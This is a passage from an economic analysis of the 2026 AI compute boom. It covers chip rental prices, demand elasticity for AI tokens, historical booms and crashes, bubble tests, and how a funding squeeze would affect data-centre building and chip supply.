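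Mike Intrator, chief executive of the neocloud CoreWeave, says its customer contracts last longer than the period over which it depreciates its chips. Such contracts protect CoreWeave from falling rents as long as its customers can pay.

Owners keep a chip running as long as its rent covers electricity and upkeep, whereas Burry's argument treats the arrival of a new chip as the end of the old one's useful life. If an H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, it costs about 14 cents an hour to run at Epoch AI's running cost of $0.9bn a year per gigawatt. It rented for about $3 an hour in late 2026. The owner might still retire it early if electricity is scarce. In September 2026 Nvidia's newer B200 rented for about twice as much and needed less than twice the power, so a site already using all its available power could earn more by replacing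 its H100s.

### Rents on older chips

H100 rents fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or roughly 34% a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Feeley. If rents kept falling at that pace, a chip would earn 78% of its six-year income in its first three years, but only half its cost would be expensed in that time if the cost were spread evenly over six years. Burry could therefore be right that reported early profits are too high, even if the chips last six years.

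Rents then partly recovered. 张 reports that Silicon Data's index rose nearly 60% in a year to about $3.11 an hour in November 2026, still below its level when it began in September 2024. If the two series are comparable, a four-year-old chip was renting for about 70% of its 2023 price. If rents had kept falling at the earlier pace, it would have rented for 28% of that price.

Rents for other chips also recovered. 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), citing Andreessen Horowitz, reports that H200 rents rose 143% between January and October 2026, and that most chips' rents had hit a low in the first quarter. CoreWeave's prices for its A100 and H100 families, the two oldest it named, rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the demand for H100s to customers who could not get enough of the newer chips.

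Older AI chips kept earning money in 2026 largely because new ones were scarce. Those earnings are good evidence against the claim that AI chips are worthless after three years, but little evidence of what the chips would be worth in a glut. Overbuilding would shorten the time older chips earn money, because customers could choose newer ones. Part of the rise in rents may not reflect demand from AI users. The financial website ZeroHedge suggested that lenders had become less willing to lend against chips, and that this pushed would-be buyers into renting.

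#### The turn in late November

SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its price for small clusters of recent Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh. After Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Three days later, The Information published *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

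The price indexes showed a milder change. H100 and H200 rents were still rising in the last week of November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Measures of rental prices can differ widely, however. In mid-October, the transaction price for an H100 was $2.74 an hour, while a typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

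Long leases may give a better warning than the indexes. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prices for some long leases fell 30% to 40% within weeks while the indexes held fairly steady. A customer signing a lease for several years cares about what chips will cost in 2027 and 2028, so this gap suggests that the market expects computing to get cheaper. That could happen even without a fall in demand, because supply may grow. JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and new American rules on Chinese companies' access to chips may leave more for American customers.

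### What a price cut does to spending

Whether cheaper computing would rescue owners of surplus capacity depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price falls 30%, purchases must rise about 43% to keep total spending the same.

| Change in quantity | Change in spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| +80% | 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, or +26% | 1.6 |
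| +43% | 0.7 × 1.43 = 1.00, or no change | 1.0 |
| +30% | 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, or −9% | 0.7 |

For large changes, the elasticity is the logarithm of the quantity ratio divided by the logarithm of the price ratio, with the sign reversed. Dividing 30% by 30% in the last row would wrongly give an elasticity of 1, because simple percentages work only for small changes.

If cloud companies have 50% more compute to sell than customers want at today's price, they must cut the price to sell it all. With an elasticity of 1.6, the price must fall 22%, and customers' total spending rises 17%. With an elasticity of 0.7, the price must fall 42%, and spending drops 14%.

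#### Chips

The chip industry has cut the price of a transistor, the basic switch on a chip, for decades without shrinking its revenue. Rhines (2019, *Chapter 2*) reports that revenue per transistor has fallen by more than 30% a year. Revenue per unit area of silicon has stayed roughly constant, so chip-makers could increase revenue only by selling more silicon.

Chip sales grew about 5% a year between 1996–2000 and 2008–12. If the price per transistor fell 30% a year, the number of transistors sold must have risen about 50% a year, which gives an elasticity of 1.1. This is an upper estimate of the response to price, because part of the growth came from a larger world economy. If economic growth alone would have raised purchases by 5% a year, the elasticity drops to exactly 1, which means falling prices had no effect on revenue.

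Customers also need years to invent products that use cheaper chips, so a glut can ruin a producer before demand rises, as happened to several memory makers.

#### Bandwidth after 2000

During the bandwidth glut, prices fell about 65% a year while internet traffic doubled annually, giving an apparent price elasticity of about 0.7. The true response to price was probably weaker, because traffic had already been doubling in 1998 and 1999. The price collapse brought no obvious extra use, though the traffic estimates are too rough to rule out a modest effect.

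Slow local connections were also holding back use, and a price cut cannot raise use much while something else is limiting it.

### The response to cheaper AI

Labs usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token prices fell 13-fold in a year, according to *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026). *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a smaller fall of 41% between March and September 2026 in the average price paid by business customers of the payments company Ramp. The two figures cover different buyers and models, and *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) points out that no single price covers the whole market.

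Optimists expect lower prices to raise total spending. They often call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Recent revenue growth is consistent with this view. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was more than five times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although tokens had become much cheaper. But the models also improved a great deal, and customers may have been paying for new abilities such as coding agents, so the same growth could have happened at constant prices.

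The autumn gives a cleaner comparison because prices fell quickly, after both leading labs cut them roughly in half. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026) reports spending growth of 1.5% across August and September, compared with 42% in July. It is a weak source because it is an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch report.

If the average price halved and spending stayed level, token use must have about doubled, which implies an elasticity of 1 if the price cut caused all of the growth. But if July's 42% was a monthly growth rate, two more months at that rate would have doubled use without a price cut, and the elasticity would be close to zero. Growth of 42% a month could not have continued for long, so the true elasticity is probably between zero and 1.

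Kedrosky reports a similar result from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Spending there has stopped growing, and the measured elasticity has dropped towards zero. With an elasticity near zero and nothing else changing, spending would fall as fast as prices, so either new users or better models must be adding to demand, or prices must have nearly stopped falling. Kedrosky warns that OpenRouter is only part of the market.

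#### Whether buyers move up to costlier models

Spending could also hold up if customers used the savings to buy better models. Such switches would raise Ramp's average price per token, but that average still fell 41%, so price cuts and switches to cheaper models outweighed them. Some companies may well be buying more of the best models while sending much more routine work to cheap ones, but the average doesn't show the two separately.

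According to Kedrosky, OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who want the newest models. Because these customers are the most likely to trade up, their flat spending is more worrying than flat spending by ordinary office workers would be.

#### Cheaper tokens and dearer chips

Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November while rents for B200 chips rose 48%, and takes this as support for the Jevons argument. If cheaper tokens had not increased use, demand for chips should have weakened.

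The comparison is less reassuring for the labs. A lab that paid the higher rent and charged the lower price would need about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. More efficient models can provide some of that increase, and labs with long leases do not pay the market rent. Some of the demand behind chip rents comes from labs' own research, which investors can fund, so rising rents do not prove that customers are paying for the compute.

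### Signs that demand is no longer elastic enough

Ramp's 41% fall in prices over six months is equivalent to about 65% a year, the same rate at which bandwidth prices fell after 2000. At that rate, customers must use 2.9 times as many tokens each year to keep revenue level, and 5.7 times as many to double it. Telecom traffic only doubled each year. If token use at the leading labs grew less than threefold in a year while prices kept falling this fast, their revenue from existing kinds of use would shrink.

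If combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic stayed flat for two quarters while prices fell, that would be evidence that cheaper computing does not raise total spending. A bad quarter at either company would be weaker evidence, because its customers may have switched to the other.

A fall in chip rents is less worrying on its own, because the supply of chips is growing so fast. It would be much more serious if older chips also sat idle when offered at prices near their running cost, because owners would then be unable to find enough customers by cutting prices, as happened to telecom carriers with their fibre in 2002.

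## How far past booms can predict the outcome for AI

A forecast for AI depends on its reference class, the group of past cases it is based on. The outlook is much worse if AI resembles the telecom carriers than if it resembles the chip-makers.

No reference class suits AI well. Debt-funded infrastructure booms based on a new technology are a close match, but there have been few of them. There are far more cases of industries whose share prices have doubled, but these include tobacco in 1961 and restaurants in 1972, which have little in common with AI.

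Famous booms are also a biased sample, because people remember them mainly for their crashes. Few people now mention the boom in American health-care shares, an example in *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018). These shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years.

### How often shares crash after doubling

Greenwood, Shleifer and You avoided this bias by picking booms with a fixed rule that did not depend on what happened next. They searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more that began within the next two years.

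They found 40 such booms, and 21 ended in a crash. They then repeated the count with other thresholds and with foreign shares.

| Minimum two-year rise, both in total and above the market | American booms | Share that crashed | Foreign booms | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period, boom or not | | 14% | | 24% |

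Shares with a high chance of crashing can still match the market on average. The American industries did so in the two years after their shares doubled, because the 19 that did not crash gained 46% on average. The other 21 gained a further 30% on average before crashing, so an investor who correctly predicted a crash could still have sold too early.

The 40 booms are also not independent. Grouping neighbouring years leaves about 15 separate periods, and five of the 21 crashes belong to the dot-com bust. With 15 independent cases, the true chance of a crash could be anywhere from under 30% to almost 80%.

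Software kept spreading throughout this period, but the industry's shares performed differently after each of three booms. They gained 128% in the two years after the 1978 boom and 42% after the 1992 boom, but fell 60% from their peak after the 1999 boom.

Booms that ended in a crash more often had rising volatility, accelerating prices and many companies issuing new shares. Sales growth did not help identify which American booms would crash, although it had some predictive power abroad. This weakens the argument that AI shares are safe because AI revenue is growing quickly. The evidence on share issues is mixed for AI. Anthropic's listing would count as an issue, but Alphabet's record sale would not, because it was only about 2% of the company's value and Greenwood and colleagues count only increases of 5% or more.

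American chip shares fell by about a quarter over October and November 2026. They would have to fall by another fifth from that level to reach the 40% drop that counts as a crash.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extended the study to 2024 and repeated it on industries from 1871 to 1938. Like Greenwood and colleagues, it found that crashes were more common after a boom. But it found that further booms were more common too, whereas Greenwood and colleagues had found further large gains less common than usual. The two teams define booms and crashes differently, which may explain the disagreement.

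### How rarely large companies keep doubling

Base rates for revenue growth seem to predict AI companies' growth poorly. You and Bye report that technology companies with more than $1bn in annual revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $6.5bn, so that rule would have implied at most $13bn a year later. They reached $30bn. The same rule then implied at most $60bn by the end of 2026, and they passed that by the summer.

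The rule was wrong twice about when growth would slow, but it may still be right that growth will slow. Almost no company has grown this fast at this size, so there are hardly any past cases to show when the slowdown usually comes.

### When investors lose and the technology survives

The British railway mania of the 1840s shows that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. Investors paid for thousands of miles of new line, and share prices collapsed when the railways earned much less than expected. The lines still carried passengers and freight for generations. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, cite Odlyzko's work on the episode as an example of expectations exceeding achievable returns. Odlyzko, who also studied the telecom crash, argues that investors at the time had reliable figures showing that demand would be too low.

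#### Pástor and Veronesi

Losses like these can occur even when investors are rational. In a model by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2009), the shares of innovative companies rise and then fall even though investors use all the information they have. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies this model to AI.

Suppose a new technology will earn its makers $300bn a year if the whole economy adopts it, and $20bn if it stays niche. Good news makes wide adoption more likely, so share prices rise. While the technology is small, its failure would barely affect most investors, so they accept a modest return. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt profits, wages and other shares at once, so investors demand a higher return for that risk. A company's value is roughly its expected profit divided by the return investors require.

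| Stage | Chance of wide adoption | Expected yearly profit | Required return | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | $48bn | 5% | $960bn |
| Boom | 50% | $160bn | 6% | $2,670bn |
| Wide use | 60% | $188bn | 10% | $1,880bn |

The value falls 30% between the last two stages, even though expected profit rises. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, nobody can predict the fall. Rises and falls look like a regular pattern only in hindsight, because historians study technologies that succeeded. The model predicts the largest swings for technologies that are very uncertain and spread quickly, and AI fits both conditions.

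The model doesn't show that AI prices are reasonable. A rational boom and an irrational one can produce the same share prices.

#### Perez

The economist Carlota Perez argued in a 2002 book that technological revolutions have two phases. In the first, installation, financiers invest heavily in new infrastructure, often to excess, and the boom ends in a crash. In the second, deployment, companies and governments learn to use that infrastructure, and most of the economic benefit arrives.

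Perez's theory fits railways and the internet well, but it rests on only five revolutions, which she dated after the fact. Its forecast for AI also depends on how one classifies AI. If AI is a new revolution, a crash should come before its widest use. If AI belongs to the deployment phase of the computer revolution, the dot-com crash was the turning point and another crash need not follow.

### Statistical tests for a bubble

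Economists also test share prices directly for bubbles. A typical test estimates how much of yesterday's price carries over into today's:

*Today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + random change*

If δ is 1, the price moves unpredictably, as share prices normally do. If δ is above 1, price rises lead to further, faster rises, which economists call explosive behaviour.

Sarkar and Wells adapted the test to allow for volatility that changes over time, because an older version flagged almost every large technology share they checked. Their version flagged six of 12 companies for 2022 to 2026. It found explosive prices starting in September 2025 at TSMC and in October 2025 at Alphabet and Micron, and all three episodes were still continuing when the data ended. It found no explosive prices in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026, but did find them in the late 1990s.

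The threshold produces a false alarm about one time in ten, so chance would explain roughly one of the six. But by a stricter measure, the 95% range for δ, only Micron was clearly above 1. Sarkar and Wells also date Nvidia's episode inconsistently, as November 2023 to September 2024 in one place and January to August 2024 in another.

An explosive share price may reflect explosive profits. The contract price of a common memory chip rose more than fivefold in the eleven months after Micron's shares were flagged, so investors who bid up the shares were right that memory prices would rise. They may still have paid too much if the shortage ends soon.

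Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran a widely used test for bubbles on simulated markets in which a new technology spread but no bubble existed. The test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so in 93% of samples of share prices and 100% of samples of price-to-dividend ratios.

They then estimated how much of the rise in real share prices came from productivity, patents and spending on information technology, and tested the remainder for explosive growth. The dot-com boom still looked explosive from December 1999 to March 2000. The AI rally of 2020 to 2025 did not, although Tesla and Apple individually showed some signs of it.

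This is moderate evidence against a general bubble in AI shares up to 2025. Chen and colleagues point out that a boom can raise technology spending and patents, in which case their adjustment hides part of any bubble. This weakness matters a great deal for AI because data centres count as technology spending, so the method could treat overbuilding as real progress. The data also end before most of the borrowing and share sales of 2026.

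#### Boom, bubble or buildout

Wang and Chen, who ran no tests of their own, propose combining company valuations, tests for explosive price growth, measures of hype and estimates of whether data centres can pay for themselves, then judging each part of the AI industry separately.

Wang and Chen's own judgments, from May 2026, are qualitative. They see the strongest support for leading chip companies, which have large sales and profits, though customers may be ordering more chips than they need. Cloud companies have strong finances but may build too much to avoid losing customers to rivals. They see more bubble-like pricing in private AI labs, speculative data-centre projects and software companies that depend on other firms' models.

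The split is plausible, but it overstates how separate the layers are, because chip companies' profits depend on spending by the weaker layers. Wang and Chen acknowledge that public accounts rarely separate AI revenue from other revenue. They also say that their framework cannot predict when a crash will happen, and that high valuations can come down through earnings growth as well as falling share prices.

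### What the IMF and central banks say

Official warnings about AI spending have become more specific during 2026. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, said the race for market share may already have caused overinvestment and expressed concern that AI companies were relying more on debt. It also compared the boom with earlier ones that ended in falling investment and recession, according to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026).

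In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed high AI valuations and rising debt among the main risks to financial markets. It warned that a fall could spread through the financing links between companies, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026). Its main growth forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate rather than crash, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

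In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had already warned about profits arriving late. Late profits were enough to ruin indebted telecom carriers, whose traffic kept growing after they failed.

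Central banks exist partly to prevent crises, so they have good reason to warn about unlikely events. Their reports are better evidence about how the effects of a fall in AI spending would spread than about how likely a fall is.

### What is different about AI

The hyperscalers' older businesses and the labs' existing revenue make a telecom-style collapse less likely. But a rich company can keep building long after lenders would have cut off a start-up, so the eventual surplus could be larger.

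AI chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so a surplus of them would disappear faster than a surplus of fibre or railway track, but it would leave less for later users. Suppliers of AI compute also depend on far fewer customers than railways, which sold tickets to millions of people. Much of the demand for AI compute comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so trouble at either lab would quickly affect its suppliers.

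AI differs most from past booms in that it may speed up its own development. Growth normally slows as a product runs out of new customers and uses. If AI systems did much of the research on better AI, new abilities could arrive fast enough to keep opening new markets, and base rates from ordinary industries would underestimate AI's growth. BIS economists accept that in that case the economic effects could differ completely from those of past innovations.

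The chip industry offers a partial precedent. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, which helped the industry grow but did not prevent repeated gluts. AI could go much further by doing the engineers' work itself, so the precedent is weak evidence about fully automated research.

Faster progress, including any from AI improving itself, could also leave the owners of 2026's data centres with losses, even as it made AI far more valuable. If AI researchers, human or automated, halved the compute needed for each task, customers would have to run twice as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. Better chip designs would make existing chips obsolete sooner.

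## How a loss of funding would reach the supply of compute

A funding contraction would first hit companies that build with borrowed money, as happened on a small scale to CoreWeave in October 2026. In June, CoreWeave had sold bonds that paid buyers 9.675% a year. By mid-October their price had dropped so far that a new buyer would earn about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave owes no more on those bonds, but new lenders would expect a similar return on the same terms.

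Credit can loosen just as quickly. Applied Digital, which builds data centres, borrowed $1.59bn in June for a site that CoreWeave will use. The interest rate was 7%, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

The October fall in bond prices also affected projects with strong tenants. Bonds for a site leased to Microsoft fell below 88 cents per dollar of face value, and bonds for Meta's Hyperion site fell to about 92 cents, according to 赵 in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售*. Investors were reacting to slower growth at Anthropic, disappointing revenue at OpenAI and OpenAI's decision to put off its share listing. The news about these two labs raised borrowing costs even for builders whose tenants were far richer than either lab.

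### Builders, leases and chip orders

If a builder borrowed the whole $38bn cost of a one-gigawatt site, five extra percentage points of interest would at first raise the site's yearly cost by $1.9bn, from $8.5bn to $10.4bn. Some projects would then no longer be worth starting.

CoreWeave is more exposed than most, because its planned capital expenditure for 2026 is almost three times its revenue. Less than half of its debt in June was in ordinary notes and convertible bonds, according to 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026). Most of the rest was equipment finance and loans that it draws in stages. In November the company said it would sell no more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. Instead, it was arranging a loan tied to customer contracts at about 7% to 7.5%, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026).

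CoreWeave did not cut its building plans. It also expects customers to pay it about $9bn in advance over three months. That would cover little more than three months of its cash shortfall, which was $7.5bn in the third quarter (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Prepayments also depend on customers having spare cash, so they could stop if the AI labs lost their funding.

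A longer squeeze would put at risk the sites that a builder has signed for but not equipped. CoreWeave has more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract and about 1.7 running. Servers and networking for the other 2.9 gigawatts would cost around $70bn, at the roughly $24bn per gigawatt used earlier.

Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, 赵 reports. Some would be taken over, and their data centres would keep running under new owners. While chips are scarce, even a cancelled order need not reduce the world's compute, because the supplier can sell the chips to the next buyer. CoreWeave's yearly capital expenditure is only about 5% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend. World compute growth would suffer only if enough buyers dropped out to leave chip factories with unsold output, which would require the hyperscalers to cut back too.

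#### Which contracts a buyer can escape

A company that wants to stop spending can drop a site at little cost if it has not yet signed a contract for it. After signing, its options depend on the contract.

| Contract | What happens if the buyer wants to stop |
|---|---|
| Short-term rental of chips | Payments end when the term does, often within months |
| Long compute contract with exit terms | The buyer can leave if it meets the conditions, as with about $214bn of Anthropic's $895bn |
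| Lease on an unfinished data centre | A late opening can postpone the rent |
| Non-cancellable lease, or compute contract with minimum payments | The buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Bonds and loans | Interest falls due regardless |
| Chip designer's orders for components | The designer usually pays for at least part of what it no longer wants |

Oracle has tested the third kind. In September 2026 it sent the developer of Project Jupiter, a large New Mexico data centre, a "force majeure" notice, which claims relief from a contract because of events outside a company's control. Oracle cited delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026). It wants protection from paying rent if the site misses its 2028 opening, and says it is not leaving the project, Free Press Journal's *Oracle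 Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports. A shortage of money would not normally count as force majeure, but it would give a tenant a strong reason to look for delays that did. About $18bn of loans connected with the project fell to distressed prices.

Applied Digital has $36.2bn of non-cancellable leases, but its shares still fell in November, according to *AI Data Center Stocks Crater On Nebius Outlook And Nvidia Uncertainty* (Prior, 2026). That makes sense if investors doubt that the tenants can pay, since a lease does not guarantee payment if the tenant goes bankrupt.

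Cancelled projects are a poor indicator of a funding contraction because projects can be cancelled for other reasons. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that $130bn of projects were cancelled or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, and links them to local opposition. Borrowing was still getting cheaper for builders such as Applied Digital in the first half of the year.

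#### Chip orders and chip factories

Cuts by data-centre builders would next reach the chip designers. Nvidia would lose sales while still committed to buying components, because it promises to buy them long before it knows its final sales. Its commitments for supply and capacity were $279bn in the quarter to July, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. The products it sold that quarter cost it about $24bn, so the commitments equalled almost three years of supply at that rate. They were $390bn a quarter later, or $540bn including Nvidia's promises to customers, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

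In early 2025 Nvidia recorded a $4.5bn charge for excess H20 chips and purchase obligations after new American export rules, according to Game Industry Library. The rules removed most of the H20's buyers because the chip was made for the Chinese market. A general slump would cost Nvidia far more, but it could absorb much of the loss. Writing off a tenth of $390bn would take less than two months of its current profit. Its suppliers would therefore keep receiving orders, or compensation, for some time after the cloud companies cut back.

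None of this had begun by late 2026. Nvidia reported that its revenue for the quarter to 25 October was 103% higher than a year earlier.

Chip-makers would probably cut their own budgets last, and those cuts would do the most lasting harm to supply, much as memory makers' cuts in 2023 contributed to the later shortage. The delays below are rough estimates, and they overlap.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
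| Investors ask for higher yields | Days to weeks after bad news |
| Indebted builders start fewer sites | One or two quarters later |
| Chip orders fall | Two to six quarters after builders cut back |
| Fewer data centres open | One to three years after builders cut back |
| Chip-makers cut their budgets | One to two years after chip sales slow |
| Too few new factories open | Two to three years after those cuts |

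A loss of funding would take about four to seven years to reduce the supply of compute by way of chip factories. If a contraction began in early 2027, the factories not built as a result would start to matter between about 2031 and 2034. Before then, a surplus would be more likely than a shortage, because factories already under construction would open in 2028. If demand for AI had not recovered by the 2030s, the missing factories would not cause a shortage then either.

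### What happens to installed compute

Suppose that installed compute is 100 units, of which owners added 60 in the past year, and that a dollar buys 40% more compute each year. If spending grows 70%, about its recent pace among hyperscalers, owners add 60 × 1.7 × 1.4 = 143 units. If spending halves, they still add 60 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 42 units, so installed compute grows 42% instead of 143%.

The table continues both cases for a second year and adds retirements of 10% of the existing stock each year.

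| | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| Units added, year 1 | 143 | 42 |
| Units added, year 2 | 340 | 29 |
| Stock after year 1 | 243 | 142 |
| Stock after year 2 | 583 | 171 |
| Stock after year 1, with retirements | 233 | 132 |
| Stock after year 2, with retirements | 549 | 148 |

After two years of cuts, spending is a quarter of its starting level, but the stock of compute is still almost 50% larger than at the start, even with retirements. That stock is only about 27% of what it would have been if the boom had continued. If spending kept halving each year, the stock would begin to shrink in the fourth year, when 14 units would be added and 15 retired.

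A 10% retirement rate is probably too high for the first two years, because more than half of the machines are less than a year old. The stock would shrink in the first year only if owners scrapped more than 42% of it.

Chip prices would probably fall too, which would offset part of the cut. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each sales dollar after the cost of its products, so it could halve its prices and still make money on every chip. If chips are half the cost of a data centre, halving their price makes compute a quarter cheaper, and the same budget buys a third more. The 42 units added in the first year of cuts would become 56.

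Slower chip progress would work slightly in the other direction. At the 30% yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimates, owners would add 39 units instead of 42. Timing is the bigger uncertainty, because chips and buildings already on order would keep arriving. The first year of a real contraction would probably look better than the example, and the second year worse.

### How the labs could keep growing

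OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could keep growing for a while by taking capacity from others, even if the market barely grew.

Anthropic has already done this. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built for its own models, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a million H100s or more at the end of 2025, so the deal raised its compute by up to 30% without any new construction. The agreement, which also covers part of a second site, costs up to $15bn a year.

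In the worked example, two labs that start with 20 of the world's 100 units of compute could quadruple their compute to 80 units in the first year even if world spending halved. They would then hold 56% of the total. They could not quadruple again in the second year, because 320 units would be almost twice the world's stock. Taking all of it would increase their compute only 2.1-fold. If the boom continued, they could quadruple three years in a row before they used nearly all the world's compute.

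| Year | Labs' compute at fourfold growth | Share if spending grows 70% a year | Share if spending halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 33% | 56% |
| 2 | 320 | 55% | Impossible |
| 3 | 1,280 | 92% | Impossible |

In practice, the labs would reach a limit sooner, because much of the compute they don't already use is not for rent. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guesses that their frontier labs use roughly half of that. Much of the rest serves their advertising and social-media businesses, which would have little reason to give it up. Cloud customers and weaker AI developers are more likely to give up capacity, as xAI did.

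Taking a larger share of compute also costs money. If rents halved, a lab that quadrupled its compute would still pay twice as much. Anthropic could probably afford that for a time because it has a large cash reserve, but OpenAI would need investors to keep funding it.

#### Moving compute from research to customers

A lab that cannot rent more compute can reallocate what it has. Anthropic spends 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, of which probably about 15 cents goes to serving customers. About 26% of its compute therefore serves customers, and the rest goes to research and other internal work.

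If the lab moves 26 units from research to customers, it can serve twice as many requests. If it sells them at the same price, its revenue doubles while its computing bill stays the same. Compute spending falls from 58% of revenue to 29%, which would make the lab very profitable. Most of the change is in scheduling, so it could take weeks or months, whereas building a new data centre takes years.

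Moving compute to customers raises revenue only if customers are waiting for it. In 2026 they often were, and Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute. If investors withdrew while demand stayed strong, the added revenue could replace much of the lost funding. It could not do so if investors withdrew because customers had stopped buying, since the extra capacity would go unused.

The switch would weaken the lab's later models. In this example, research compute falls by about a third, from 74 units to 48, leaving less for experiments and for training the next model. A lab that had planned to triple its research compute would have less than a quarter of what it planned. Customers would notice little at first, since the existing models would work as well as before. They would notice later, when a competitor that had protected its research released a better model.

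OpenAI has another source of capacity because many people use ChatGPT without paying. It could set tighter limits on free use and give the freed compute to paying customers, without taking any from research. It would then lose some future subscribers and some of the people it could show advertisements to.

### Cheap capacity without a crash

Builders could also add too much compute while funding holds up. Machines would then stand idle, and owners would cut rents to fill them. A funding contraction can have the opposite effect, raising rents by cutting off new supply. CoreWeave's managers said that prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, shortly before lenders turned against the company. 赵 similarly quotes Tom Murphy of the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle as saying that local opposition makes working data centres more valuable.

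Lower rents would help labs with short contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0bn of its $9.9bn third-quarter computing bill on short-term capacity. If that capacity had rented for half as much, its operating loss of about $0.6bn would have been a profit of about $1.9bn. Its long contracts would not get cheaper, so a new competitor could rent at the lower price while Anthropic kept paying the old one. OpenAI has the same problem for longer because it has signed 20-year leases for a campus in Ohio.

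Google mostly owns its chips, so lower rents would reduce its cloud income. Its own AI lab could use any idle machines for little more than the cost of running them.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would gain more because they spend far more on compute relative to their sales than the leading labs do. Z.ai's computing bill was about seven times its revenue in the first half of 2025. Halving its rents would have cut that to three and a half times, leaving a heavy loss but one that investors could fund for longer. American rules on remote access to chips would limit how much Chinese developers such as Z.ai could rent.

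Cloud companies with idle chips could also offer open models at prices close to running cost. The leading labs would then have to charge less for any work that open models do well enough. Cheap capacity could therefore lower the labs' revenue more than their costs, especially for labs with long leases.

Governments and universities would get more compute from a fixed budget. They could also buy sites from bankrupt owners, as private investors bought telecom networks after 2001.

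### Would richer companies or governments fill the gap?

Optimists argue that if lenders withdrew, companies with plenty of cash would step in. Several have already done so for particular projects, including Google and Broadcom, which guaranteed parts of Anthropic's build-out.

Nvidia has gone furthest. According to Jon Peddie Research, it agreed in August 2026 to support the credit behind about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity on an Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease and that will hold Nvidia equipment. GfxSpeak puts the support at up to $105bn. Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies.

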